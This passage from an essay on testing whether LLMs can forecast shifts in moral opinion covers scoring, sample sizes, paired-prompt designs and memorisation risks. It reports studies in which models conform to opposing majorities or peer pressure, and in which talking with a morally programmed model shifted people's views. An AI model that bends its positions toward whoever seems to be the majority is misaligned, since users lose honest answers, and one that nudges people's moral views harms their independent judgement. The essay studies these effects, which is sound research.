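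A Brier score also means little unless you know how hard the questions were. A model that always states the true rate scores 0.09 if 10% of views reverse, but 0.25 if half do. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the same point about prediction markets, and compares models with the base rate and with each other on the same questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 in an earlier round of ForecastBench. That gap is eight times the gap between always saying 5% and always saying 10% when 10% of views reverse.

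Only a large test could detect that a model's probabilities were half what they should be. Distinguishing a true reversal rate of 10% from a predicted rate of 5% takes about 185 independent views, given a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Around 9 views would reverse if the model were right, and 18 or 19 if the true rate were 10%. Gallup's list provided only four consensus views, so a test of this size would need data from many countries.

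Moral views also change together, so the test needs more of them. If the views fall into groups of ten, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2, researchers need 2.8 times as many views (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 518. Even that may be too few, because countries also influence each other.

Testers can learn more from each question by having models forecast the level of support, with a range, as well as the chance of a reversal. A fall from 80% to 65% isn't a reversal, but it is strong evidence against a model that gave a 90% range of 77% to 84%.

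### Testing deference with paired prompts

To see how a model uses majority opinion, researchers can give it two prompts that differ only in the reported majority. In the zoo example, both prompts would include the same facts about elephants and the same arguments for and against keeping them, but one would say that 80% of adults find the practice acceptable and the other that 80% find it wrong. The researchers would ask for the probability that the practice is wrong, an answer to the teacher's question, and a booking. They need all three because a model's stated opinions may not carry over into its advice, as *Think Again!* (2025) points out.

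How a model should respond depends on why one thinks it should defer. The table shows what should change when the reported majority switches from "acceptable" to "wrong".

| Reason for deference | Probability that it is wrong | Answer to the teacher | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: only arguments count | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Agreement is evidence | Rises, more so if people judged independently | Becomes somewhat more critical | Changes only if the rise is large enough |
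| Imposing a minority view is illegitimate | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes from the zoo to a museum |
| The majority decides what is right | Rises to near certainty | Becomes "it's wrong" | Changes from the zoo to a museum |

A model can reasonably combine the second and third reasons. Its probability would then move a little while its booking changed completely.

Another pair of prompts would keep present support at 80% and vary the trend, so that support was 90% ten years ago in one prompt and 70% in the other. The model's forecast of a reversal should usually be higher in the first prompt. Its probability that the practice is wrong should rise only if it treats opinion as tending to change for good reasons. Researchers can check this by putting the model's own estimates into the formula for moral error. If those estimates imply an 18% chance that the present view is mistaken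 but the model's answer is 60%, it is giving the trend far too much weight.

Some responses are hard to defend on almost any view, such as being swayed as much by a 51% majority as by a 95% one.

Existing experiments use parts of this design. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) places a model in a meeting of 20 that will decide by majority vote, varies the social setting, and measures how often the model abandons its initial preference. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the opposing majority shrank from six agents to three. The questions in that study had correct answers, though, so the researchers could tell when conforming was a mistake.

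*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer. It examines how other people's views and the social context affect eight models' positions on 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. People respond to the views of others too. In an experiment with 2,159 participants, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) found that brief summaries of group opinion, without any arguments, could shift moral judgements.

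*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that most of the conformity in peer-pressure tests occurs even when nobody in particular expresses the opposing view. Researchers who use paired prompts should therefore include a version that states the opposing answer without attributing it to anyone. They also have to make the reported poll believable. A model that knows the real American figures may ignore false ones, so a survey of an unnamed town or about an unfamiliar practice would work better.

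### Waiting, leaks and influence

The most obvious obstacle is the wait for results. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity in 2022, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 near-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025. A test of forecasts about moral change would also have to begin with short-term results. Erosion should provide some of these, because it was more common than reversal on Gallup's list. But a model that predicts erosion well over five years could still be bad at predicting reversals over fifty.

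Testing models on past surveys avoids the wait for new results but may reward them for memorising answers. In Bang's study, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey but only 13 to 79 on the other six programmes, which suggests that some of the survey's answers were in its training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the same reason for doubting claims that models beat superforecasters on questions with known answers. Historically bounded models can reduce the problem, but for current models the safest method is to record forecasts before the interviews begin. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports something similar on a small scale. The researchers registered their plans, then surveyed the same Americans in September, October and November 2026, after the model's training data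 ended. Testing forecasts of moral opinion would require a much longer series of surveys.

A widely used model could also change the opinion it predicts. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* reports that talking with a model programmed to favour moral duties and rules made people more likely to reject new social and political policies. A model programmed to judge acts by their consequences also changed people's moral inclinations, but had no systematic effect on their views of the policies. Researchers could keep the forecasts sealed until the survey results arrive, so that nobody adopts or resists a view because of a prediction, but they can't stop the same model from arguing for that view in millions of conversations. Comparing countries where people use the model often with countries where they rarely do would give some idea of its influence, although those countries differ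 in many other ways.

### What a good score would support

Surveys can show whether a view lost its majority, but there is no agreed way to check whether the view was mistaken. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to treating average moral judgements as correct, and gives the example of hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. A model could improve its Brier score by correctly predicting that this hostility will last. The score therefore tests a model's estimate of the chance that a view will be reversed, but not its estimate of the chance that the view is mistaken.

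If a model beat all the simple forecasts on several hundred views over ten years, people would have good reason to trust its probabilities for similar views, countries and periods. A city could then rely on those probabilities when negotiating a long contract for an elephant house.
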